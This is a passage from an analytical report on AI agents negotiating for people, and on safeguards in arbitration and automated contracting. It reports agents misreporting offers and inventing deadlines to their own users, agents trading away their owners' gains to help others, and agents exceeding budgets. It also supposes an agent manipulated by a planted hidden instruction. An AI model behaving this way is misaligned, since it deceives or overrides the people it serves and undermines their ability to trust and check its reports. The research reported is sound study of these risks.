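The rest of the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls skill at instructing an agent "machine fluency" and warns that it could be a new source of inequality. It also mentions "specification hazard", roughly the danger that the instructions fail to capture what the principal wants.

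In Project Deal, by contrast, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better results. Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but noted that this was "somewhat in tension" with the findings of Imas and colleagues. The table shows the estimated effects and, in brackets, rough 95 percent intervals calculated from the published p-values.

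| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to $2.70) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to $4.50) |
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13) | +5.2 points (−8 to 18) |

The ranges for aggressive instructions are wide enough that aggressive buyers might have saved $3.30 an item, more than the estimated benefit of having Opus. Project Deal therefore gives no good evidence that aggressive instructions help, but it was too small to show that they don't.

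The two studies also measured different things. In one, Claude read the interviews and sorted people by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining. Imas and colleagues captured everything that varied between writers, including clarity, strategy and which facts they thought to mention. So aggressiveness could be useless even if the other differences mattered a lot.

The treatment of asking prices may explain more. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Most of the gap disappeared once Anthropic accounted for those prices. That adjustment is right for testing whether a tough manner helps, but an asking price is also an instruction, and perhaps the most important one a seller gives. If two people own similar lamps and one tells the agent to start at $40 instead of $20, the adjustment removes much of the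 benefit of starting higher. It also removes differences in quality, because people ask more for better lamps, so the data can't show how much of the $6 came from instructions.

Finally, Claude asked everyone in Project Deal about prices, preferences and style instead of having them write their agents' instructions from scratch, so even people who were bad at writing prompts ended up with reasonably complete ones. In the study by Imas and colleagues, people wrote the instructions themselves, so differences in skill could affect the results much more.

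Liang and Xu provide some evidence that the content of instructions can matter a great deal. Their agents' instructions stated how much each side would lose by waiting. These figures accounted for 90 percent of the differences their design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. A firm in a hurry could tell its agent to act as if the firm would lose nothing by waiting. In these experiments, however, both agents knew both sides' figures. Outside the laboratory, the other side would have to trust that the firm was as patient as its agent appeared.

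### A second market, for books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agents understood their preferences.

The agents put 61 percent of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, whereas guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and better negotiating would not have fixed that.

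The researchers then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. This is better evidence than the single set of interviews in Project Deal. But they chose the instructions they compared, so the repeated markets don't show how much ordinary people differ in their ability to write instructions.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Financial Times report, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower, so that every agent could bring one home. This is unusually direct evidence that agents will give up some of their principals' gains to benefit other people. It was fairly harmless here, since the event was meant to give everyone a book they would enjoy. It would matter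 more to the pedestrian from the earlier examples if an agent accepted $5,000 less to keep the negotiation fair for the insurer.

### Users who stay involved

Participants in Project Deal couldn't change their instructions or approve a deal once trading began. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of keeping the user involved, although a language model played the user. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games.

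In the baseline, the agent was given a full written description of the user's preferences and worked alone. In the other conditions, one side had a user present who had to approve the final deal.

| User's involvement | Change in the user's payout |
| --- | --- |
| Advised at the start and answered questions throughout | +13.7% |
| Advised only at the start | +7.0% |
| Replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

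The written description already contained the user's preferences, so the gain probably came from how users steered their agents rather than from extra facts. Agents with an active user opened more aggressively on average. The gain was largest, about 36 percent, when the parties haggled over a single price. It was close to zero in two games where they divided several kinds of goods and could gain by finding good trades. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19 percent more with an active user, while Claude Sonnet 5 earned 1.7 percent more, which could be due to chance.

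This may be another reason why instructions had so little effect in Project Deal. After a short interview at the start, the agent has to decide alone what "negotiate hard" means when a buyer offers $38 for the bike, whereas a user who saw that offer could reject it.

But an agent that talks to its user can also mislead them. In 14.3 percent of games, agents behaved badly towards their own users, for example by reporting a $48 offer as $52 or inventing a deadline. Their misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. Pan and colleagues found that this behavior didn't correlate with payouts, so a good result doesn't show that the agent was honest. The simulated users couldn't read the messages between the agents, and many real users wouldn't read them even if they could.

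The simulated user always knew its preferences and always answered, whereas real people are busy and may approve deals without much thought. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user and asking law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair result.

### Walmart and its suppliers

Walmart's supplier negotiations involve much more money, but only Walmart's side uses an AI negotiator. Its 2022 trial used software from Pactum and saved an average of 1.5 percent. Liang and Xu write that Walmart has since used Pactum's agents with thousands of suppliers, but their source is Pactum's website.

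The software mainly handles what purchasing departments call tail spend, the many small contracts that staff don't have time to negotiate. A saving of 1.5 percent on a $100,000 contract is $1,500, which wouldn't pay for much of a human buyer's time, but across 2,000 such contracts it would be $3 million. Automation was valuable to Walmart even if the software bargained no better than a person, because many of these negotiations would not have happened otherwise.

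Independent figures on the program are hard to find. The 1.5 percent saving also doesn't show how well the software negotiates unless it is compared with the saving from similar suppliers who dealt with a human buyer. A company with thousands of suppliers could easily make that comparison by randomly assigning contracts to the software or a human buyer.

Unlike the volunteers in Project Deal, the suppliers could protect themselves by reading each offer and refusing it. About a third of them ended up without a deal. But each supplier saw only its own negotiation, while Walmart could see which offers hundreds of suppliers had accepted and use that to improve the next menu.

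### What changes for people with a single dispute

In the older systems, an injured claimant had nothing comparable to the insurer's valuation software. Project Deal suggests that AI representatives could narrow that gap with little effort. After a conversation of less than ten minutes, people with no particular talent for haggling had a competent negotiator that worked for a week without supervision.

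A repeat player could still tell much more easily whether its agent was any good. Anthropic estimated the price gap between Opus and Haiku from 782 transactions, many of them repeated sales of the same item. A participant with five deals could not have detected a $2.50 gap among items that sold for between a few dollars and $65. An insurer could randomly assign its claims to two agents and know within months which one paid less, whereas the pedestrian sees one settlement and has nothing to compare it with.

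Practice adds to this advantage. The MIT entrants could test their instructions against other agents before the final round, and an insurer could do the same all year. If the person writing the instructions matters as much as Imas and colleagues found, the insurer would have an advantage even when the pedestrian used the same model.

Interviews like those in Project Deal might help people who are bad at writing prompts. If a good interviewer can draw the necessary facts out of anyone, these people should lose less, and the quality of the model they can afford would matter more. A fairly simple experiment could test this by having half the participants write their own instructions and the other half answer an interviewer's questions, with the same model negotiating for everyone. If results varied less in the interviewed group, that would also explain much of Anthropic's disagreement with Imas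 and colleagues.

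## Which safeguards reduced gaming and unfairness

Giving an occasional claimant a better agent does not stop a repeat player from filing disputes in bulk, tuning its software or choosing a friendly arbitrator. Regulators have tried to limit all three practices, but they usually applied each new rule to everyone at once. That left no comparison group, so the evidence for most safeguards is weak.

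### State entry rules and the federal system

Virginia runs its own arbitration for surprise bills that state law covers. The Virginia Bureau of Insurance counted 252 decisions from May 2024 to May 2025, and providers won 45 percent of them. Over roughly the same period, the federal system received more than 34,000 Virginia disputes. Hoadley and colleagues compare Virginia with the federal system and other states.

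| System | Volume | Provider won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | 252 decisions | 45% |
| Washington | Not stated | about 60% |
| New Jersey | Not stated | about 66% |
| New York | Not stated | about 81% |
| Texas | More than 500,000 disputes | Not stated |
| Federal, 2024 | 1.46 million disputes | 85% |

Virginia had a similar result the previous year, when providers won 42 percent of 268 decisions, according to the Virginia Bureau of Insurance's *Health Insurance Balance Billing Arbitration Annual Report* (2024). The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Balance Billing And Arbitration Annual Report* (2025) puts their share at 49 percent of 263 decisions.

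Anthem, which highlighted the contrast in its lawsuit against SCP Health, attributes it to Virginia's explicit guardrails and guidance from state officials. That may be right, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Virginia's 252 cases are decisions, while the 34,000 federal cases are filings, including disputes that the parties later settled or arbitrators rejected. Providers' 85 percent win rate in federal cases is a national figure, and their rate in federal cases from Virginia could differ. The two systems also give arbitrators different standards for a fair price and cover different health plans, since many large employers' plans fall outside state law.

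Differences in medical specialty probably don't explain the gap. Insurers won 68 percent of Virginia's emergency-medicine decisions, which was better than their overall record there. Emergency medicine is also the largest specialty in the federal system, where providers win most cases.

The safeguard most relevant to bulk filing came too late to affect these results. In August 2025, the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Order Establishing Proceeding* (2025) proposed to stop insurers and providers from starting arbitration so often that it indicated "a general business practice". The commission adopted its amendments in March 2026, but its *Order Adopting Amendments* (2026) dropped a proposed duty for insurers to consider past arbitration results when deciding what to pay. That duty might have reduced disputes by making insurers' first payments more realistic.

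New York's 81 percent shows that a state system doesn't automatically produce balanced results. In Texas, the parties settled about two-thirds of disputes during a 30-day negotiation period. That rate isn't directly comparable with the federal record, because Texas counts disputes before those talks and the federal system counts them after talks have failed. In the insurers' national survey, providers refused the first payment on 24 percent of claims, and negotiation resolved three-quarters of those (18 percent of claims), so Texas may not be unusually good at settling.

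A more convincing study would compare the same doctors' disputes with employers' plans before and after those plans opted into a state system. Plans that expected to gain would be more likely to opt in, so researchers would also need to follow similar plans that didn't.

An entry check for AI representatives could require proof that the parties had a contract, had already negotiated and were still within the deadline. A limit on frequent filing would have to apply to the principal rather than the agent, because a firm could divide its disputes among a hundred copies of its agent. But such a limit could still block a large firm's valid claims as well as its weak ones.

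### The 2026 federal rule

Federal officials finalized their own changes in May 2026. The table combines terms from CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) with dates from Groom Law Group (2026) and CMS's *Federal IDR Operations Implementation Timeline*.

| Change | Starting point |
| --- | --- |
| Each side pays the government $15 instead of $115 | Disputes filed from June 11, 2026 |
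| A batch can contain at most 50 services | Negotiations starting from November 1, 2026 |
| After a decision on a batch, the filer waits 30 business days instead of 90 calendar days to bring a similar dispute | Negotiations starting from November 1, 2026 |
| Insurers mark bills with standard codes showing whether the federal process applies | Treatment from January 1, 2027 |
| The parties send negotiation notices and responses through the federal portal | After the government announces that the portal is ready |
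| Arbitrators check eligibility within five business days of their final selection | After the government announces that the portal is ready |
| Insurers register their plans with the government | After the government announces that the registry is ready |

The portal notices and the registry seem the most promising changes. Anthem accuses HaloMD of giving false negotiation dates and plan types. Under the new rule, the portal would record when the negotiation started, and the arbitrator could look up the plan type in the registry. An automated filer would gain much less from a false statement if the arbitrator already had the correct information. Federal officials also plan to verify users' identities when they move the process to a new online system in late 2026.

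There are no useful results yet. The latest figures run to the end of June 2026, and nearly all the disputes in them came before the fee cut. The first disputes under the batching limit can't reach an arbitrator before mid-December, because the parties must first negotiate for 30 business days.

The lower fee makes the process more affordable for small practices, but federal officials expect that it could increase the number of disputes, according to Holland & Hart.

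Earlier fee changes give little guidance on the size of that effect. In August 2023 a judge struck down a sixfold fee increase, and the fee returned to $50. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that the same ruling removed restrictions on batching and that CMS temporarily suspended the process, so later filings can't show the effect of the fee alone. The fee later rose to $115, but this did not stop annual disputes from more than doubling between 2023 and 2024. They might have risen even faster at $50.

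The fee is also a poor deterrent because the side that receives a dispute pays it too. For the 954 Virginia disputes that SCP Health filed in one day, each side would have owed about $110,000 under the old fee, compared with about $14,000 at $15 per dispute. A deposit that only the filer paid, refunded if the dispute was eligible, would discourage careless filing without charging the other side. It would also give an AI filing service a financial reason to check each dispute's eligibility. Congress could also penalise parties that file many ineligible disputes, as Hoadley and Watts suggest. Neither idea has been tested in the federal process.

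The original process had no batching limit, and the new one is looser than the 25 items officials first proposed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A radiology group with 500 similar scans will need to file at least ten disputes. That will add arbitrators' fees, but software can prepare ten filings almost as easily as one. The limit may therefore make each case more manageable but increase the number of cases.

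### Waiting periods and fixed prices

The federal process also has a waiting period, which officials have evaluated. After an arbitrator decides a dispute, the filer normally has to wait 90 days before bringing another against the same insurer over the same or a similar service. Congress hoped the parties would use the decision to settle later bills.

CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the waiting period has reduced disputes. Filers brought about 11 percent of disputes after a waiting period ended, so the delay had not produced a settlement in those cases. The rule created more arguments about eligibility. Insurers cited the waiting period in objections to 11 percent of disputes, but arbitrators rejected only about 4 percent of disputes on that ground. A health-plan association complained that providers switched arbitration firms to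 make early filings harder to spot. Some providers complained that each new decision restarted the waiting period, which could keep them out of arbitration for years.

The waiting period has applied since the process began, so the report has no earlier period for comparison. An AI representative could track every expiry date and file on the first permitted day. A waiting period for AI representatives would probably work better if paired with a default price from the last decision, so that the parties had something to settle on.

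Abolishing arbitration would be a more drastic remedy. Roll Call's *Surprise billing dispute process in 'crisis,' groups say* (2026) reports that 67 health-care and advocacy groups asked Congress in September 2026 to tie payments to Medicare or median in-network rates instead. Before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a payment standard would save more than arbitration, but that was only a forecast. A fixed standard would also give both sides a stronger reason to fight over how officials calculated it. It would leave AI representatives little to negotiate, which might be fine for a routine scan but not for an injury claim that depends on individual facts.

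### What Allstate had to change

Audits can address unfairness that entry checks miss, such as a program that undervalues every injury. Allstate's 2010 agreement with regulators, which the Idaho Department of Insurance published, moved control over tuning from regional managers to the head office.

Under the agreement, the head office had to select claims for tuning in a uniform way:

1. It started with all closed Colossus claims since the last tuning, then removed several categories, such as claims that paid nothing and claims that reached the policy limit.
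2. It removed claims whose payment, relative to the top of the software's range, was at least three standard deviations from the median.
3. It flagged remaining payments that were at least 50 percent above or below the top of the range. Staff could exclude these only if factors outside the software had significantly influenced the payment.
4. It rechecked at least 10 percent of the proposed exclusions and drew a statistical sample for each region.
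5. It generally adjusted the curve if total payments were below 98 percent or above 102 percent of the software's recommendations.

These rules would make it harder for a regional manager to omit inconvenient jury verdicts, but they could still remove more high payments than low ones. Suppose the median claim settles at the recommended figure, with a standard deviation of 40 percent. The second step would remove payments above 220 percent of the recommendation or below minus 20 percent. Payments can't be negative, so this step would remove only high ones. Leaving out claims that paid nothing has the opposite effect, and the overall result would depend on how many claims each step removed.

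The target in the last step doesn't help either if the recommendations are themselves too low, because payments can still match them.

Allstate also agreed not to reward adjusters for settling above or below the software's value. That removed one reason for adjusters to push claimants below the recommended range. However, the agreement does not expressly prohibit bonuses for reducing total payments, and even without such bonuses, an insurer could save money by lowering the range itself.

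Internal auditors had to check whether staff entered claims accurately and followed the tuning procedure. Regulators could conduct annual compliance reviews until the end of 2015, when the agreement expired. The notice claimants received about Colossus did not include the injury codes or the dollar range.

No public evidence shows that these duties raised or lowered payments. The annual reviews checked only whether Allstate followed the agreement, which it could do while still paying too little. Regulators could have learned more by comparing payments for similar injuries across Allstate's 119 tuning regions, before and after the new procedure. If payments rose mainly in regions that had previously omitted verdicts, the uniform rules would have been a likely cause.

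AI representatives would be easier to test than Allstate's adjusters. A regulator could submit the same thousand fictional injury claims to an insurer's agent before and after each update, then compare the offers themselves rather than paperwork. The regulator could also change one detail at a time, such as whether the claimant had a lawyer. The test claims would need to resemble real ones, or the agent might treat them differently. The regulator would also still need an independent estimate of what the injuries were worth.

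### Publishing who decided each case

In July 2026, federal officials began naming the arbitration firm behind each surprise-billing decision, as CMS's *Independent dispute resolution reports* explains. This showed how widely the firms' rulings differ, but it is too soon to know whether the publicity will change the firms' behavior.

Publishing arbitrators' records could worsen the imbalance between providers and insurers while providers have the first choice of arbitrator. A provider's AI representative could use the latest data to choose the firm with the most favorable record. An insurer's AI representative could use the same data to object, but publication would help more if neither side controlled the choice.

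### Choosing the decision-maker

The best estimate of how much choosing the arbitrator helps a party comes from disputes between investors and their brokers. The parties receive a random list of possible arbitrators, strike out some names and rank the rest. Arbitrators earn money only if the parties choose them. A brokerage firm with many cases can learn which arbitrators tend to favor investors and strike them out, while most investors go through the process only once.

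In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), Egan, Matvos and Seru used the random lists to compare the arbitrators the parties chose with those they could have chosen. Their model of the selection process implied that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award to investors by about $60,000.

About 40 percent of that effect came from the pool of arbitrators, which leans towards the industry. Arbitrators compete for cases, so they have a reason to avoid being known as generous to investors, and even a well-informed investor has to choose from that pool. The other 60 percent came from firms being better than investors at choosing arbitrators from it.

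The $60,000 is an estimate from a model, not the result of a trial of random selection. It is still more credible than a simple comparison of arbitrators' records because the lists are random. A firm can't decide who appears on the list, so differences between the chosen and rejected names are evidence about its choices.

In the model, giving the parties more choice of arbitrators helped informed investors but hurt uninformed ones, who didn't know whom to choose. Paying arbitrators more had the same effect.

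AI representatives could supply that knowledge cheaply by reading every arbitrator's published decisions. If only a few investors had AI representatives, they would still face a pool of arbitrators that tended to favor the industry. If most investors had them, arbitrators would risk losing work by favoring firms, and the pool might become more balanced. Random selection would be simpler and also protect people without an AI representative.

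In domain-name disputes, the trademark owner bringing the complaint chooses which organisation handles it. Michael Geist's *Fair.com?* (2001) examined about 3,000 early cases. Trademark owners won about 82 or 83 percent of the time at the two most popular providers, but 63 percent at a smaller one, eResolution, which closed later that year. Trademark owners also won 83 percent of cases before a single panelist and 60 percent before a panel of three, where the provider had less influence over who sat on the panel.

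These gaps suggest that providers competed for trademark owners' business, but unanswered complaints explain some of the difference between panels. People who registered a name and ignored the complaint rarely had a three-member panel, because they got one only if the trademark owner requested it. In the 2002 study that Edwards and Wilson cite, 52 percent of registrants failed to respond, and trademark owners won 96 percent of those cases. If single panelists saw a similar mix, trademark owners would have won about 69 percent of their contested cases, and the gap from three-member panels would be about 9 points instead of 23.

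Geist recommended using three-member panels for all contested cases and capping each panelist's share of the caseload. But three panelists cost more, and people with strong defenses may have been more willing to request them, so the remaining gap is not a reliable estimate of the reform's effect. Randomly assigning cases to one or three panelists would measure that effect directly.

Companies that sold AI arbitrators would have the same incentive. If a company lost customers whenever its model ruled against them, it would have a reason to train the model to favor them. Letting the two sides' agents choose an arbitrator together would help only if both sides had good information about its record.

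### Who is bound when an agent accepts

A fair arbitrator can't help much if nobody knows whether the agents made a valid contract. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) offers countries a template for rules on that question, but it is not binding until a country enacts it.

Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on how to decide who is treated as having taken the system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. So if the injured pedestrian uses an agent to negotiate and it accepts $45,000, the pedestrian generally can't get out of the settlement by saying the software made the decision.

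Under an optional provision, the other side can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the pedestrian's agent accepted $45 because the insurer's agent planted a hidden instruction, the insurer would struggle to claim that it thought the pedestrian expected this. It would be much harder to apply the provision to an agent that accepted $41,000 after a friendly conversation, because a poor deal is not necessarily unexpected.

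This provision reduces the profit from the crudest manipulation, but no published comparison shows whether it deters anyone. It could also cause new disputes about what a user expected. Clear records of each agent's authority would help, as long as the other side could see that authority but not the reservation value.

### Loyalty, limits and human approval

Attribution rules protect the other party to a deal, while a duty of loyalty protects the principal. Human agents such as lawyers already owe their clients this duty. Software can't pay damages, so a similar duty would have to fall on the company that supplied or ran the AI representative. The duty could prohibit the company from taking payments from the other side or training the representative to prefer quick settlements that earned the company a fee.

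Stocker and Lehr argue that revealing whose interests an agent serves is not enough, because users also need some way to measure what the agent achieved for them. Project Deal supports this, since people represented by the weaker model did not notice that they got worse prices. A court would also struggle to judge an agent from one low settlement, which could result from disloyalty, incompetence or a weak claim. A supplier could run regular tests with known reservation values and publish the results, but nobody has shown that a legal duty to do so improves settlements.

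Spending limits are easier to enforce, because a separate program can block any deal over the limit. Telling the agent to stay within a limit is less reliable, since some buyers' agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments exceeded their budgets. A program enforcing those budgets would have stopped all of those purchases, but it would not have produced better deals.

The separate program could also keep the buyer's limit secret from the agent, though this arrangement is untested. An agent that knew only the buyer's target price could not reveal the limit or use it to decide what to offer. But the other side might discover the limit by making slightly different offers and watching which ones the program blocked, so the program should also restrict the number of attempts.

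The evidence on human approval is more direct, although a language model played the human. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, these simulated users earned more when they advised their agents, but not when they only approved the final deal.

Users also need accurate information to decide whether to approve a deal. Some agents in those experiments misreported offers to their own users, so a platform should show the user the other side's actual offer, not just the agent's summary. It could require approval only for unusual or expensive deals, since people asked to approve every $5 purchase will probably stop reading. Researchers still need to test both measures with real people.

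### Mediating the choice of agents

Most safeguards for AI representatives apply once the agents are negotiating. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when principals choose their agents' models, instructions and tools. Each principal's best choice depends on the other's, so individually sensible choices can leave both worse off.

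They illustrate this with invented payoffs for two firms negotiating a contract. Each firm can use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also buy a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position.

| Choices | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cheap, second has the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
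| Both cheap, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left alone, the firms end up in the first row. Both would do better in the second, but either could then gain by switching to a cheap model, so they won't stay there without a binding agreement. If the platform bans the tool, they end up in the third row, where their combined gains are higher but the second firm is slightly worse off and would have good reason to object.

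A platform could use payments instead of bans. In another example, two firms each prefer a different communication format, and both lose if their formats don't match. The platform promises a bonus to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then the best choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never has to pay. This works only if the firms believe the platform would pay, and it favors the firm that already preferred ordinary language.

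Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to data from bargaining experiments with 13 models. They treated the models' average results as payoffs and calculated which model each principal would choose. Limiting both sides to most of Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent. Recommending particular pairs of models and giving vouchers to principals who followed the recommendation raised it by about 30 percent, or about 20 percent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

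These results were calculated rather than observed on a platform that tried either policy. The calculations assume that principals know how every pair of models performs and choose accordingly, but people with a single dispute would rarely know this. The models were also old, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the strongest choices. The Gemini result was fragile because, if the platform allowed one more Gemini model, the principals could settle on a pair that did worse than if the platform had done nothing.

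Requiring both sides to use one company's models would also give that company influence over both, which is a concern because there is little evidence on whether similar agents favor each other. A platform that sold models could use the requirement to exclude competitors while presenting it as a public benefit. An independent mediator would be more trustworthy, but it would need to publish each side's expected gain as well as the total.

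Mediation after a deal avoids some of these problems because both principals can keep the deal they already have. Yang and Nyarko tested that approach with people, but no one has yet run a field trial of mediation over how agents are designed. Such a trial could randomly assign pairs of principals to choose designs freely, receive recommendations or choose from a restricted list, then compare each side's gains and the total.
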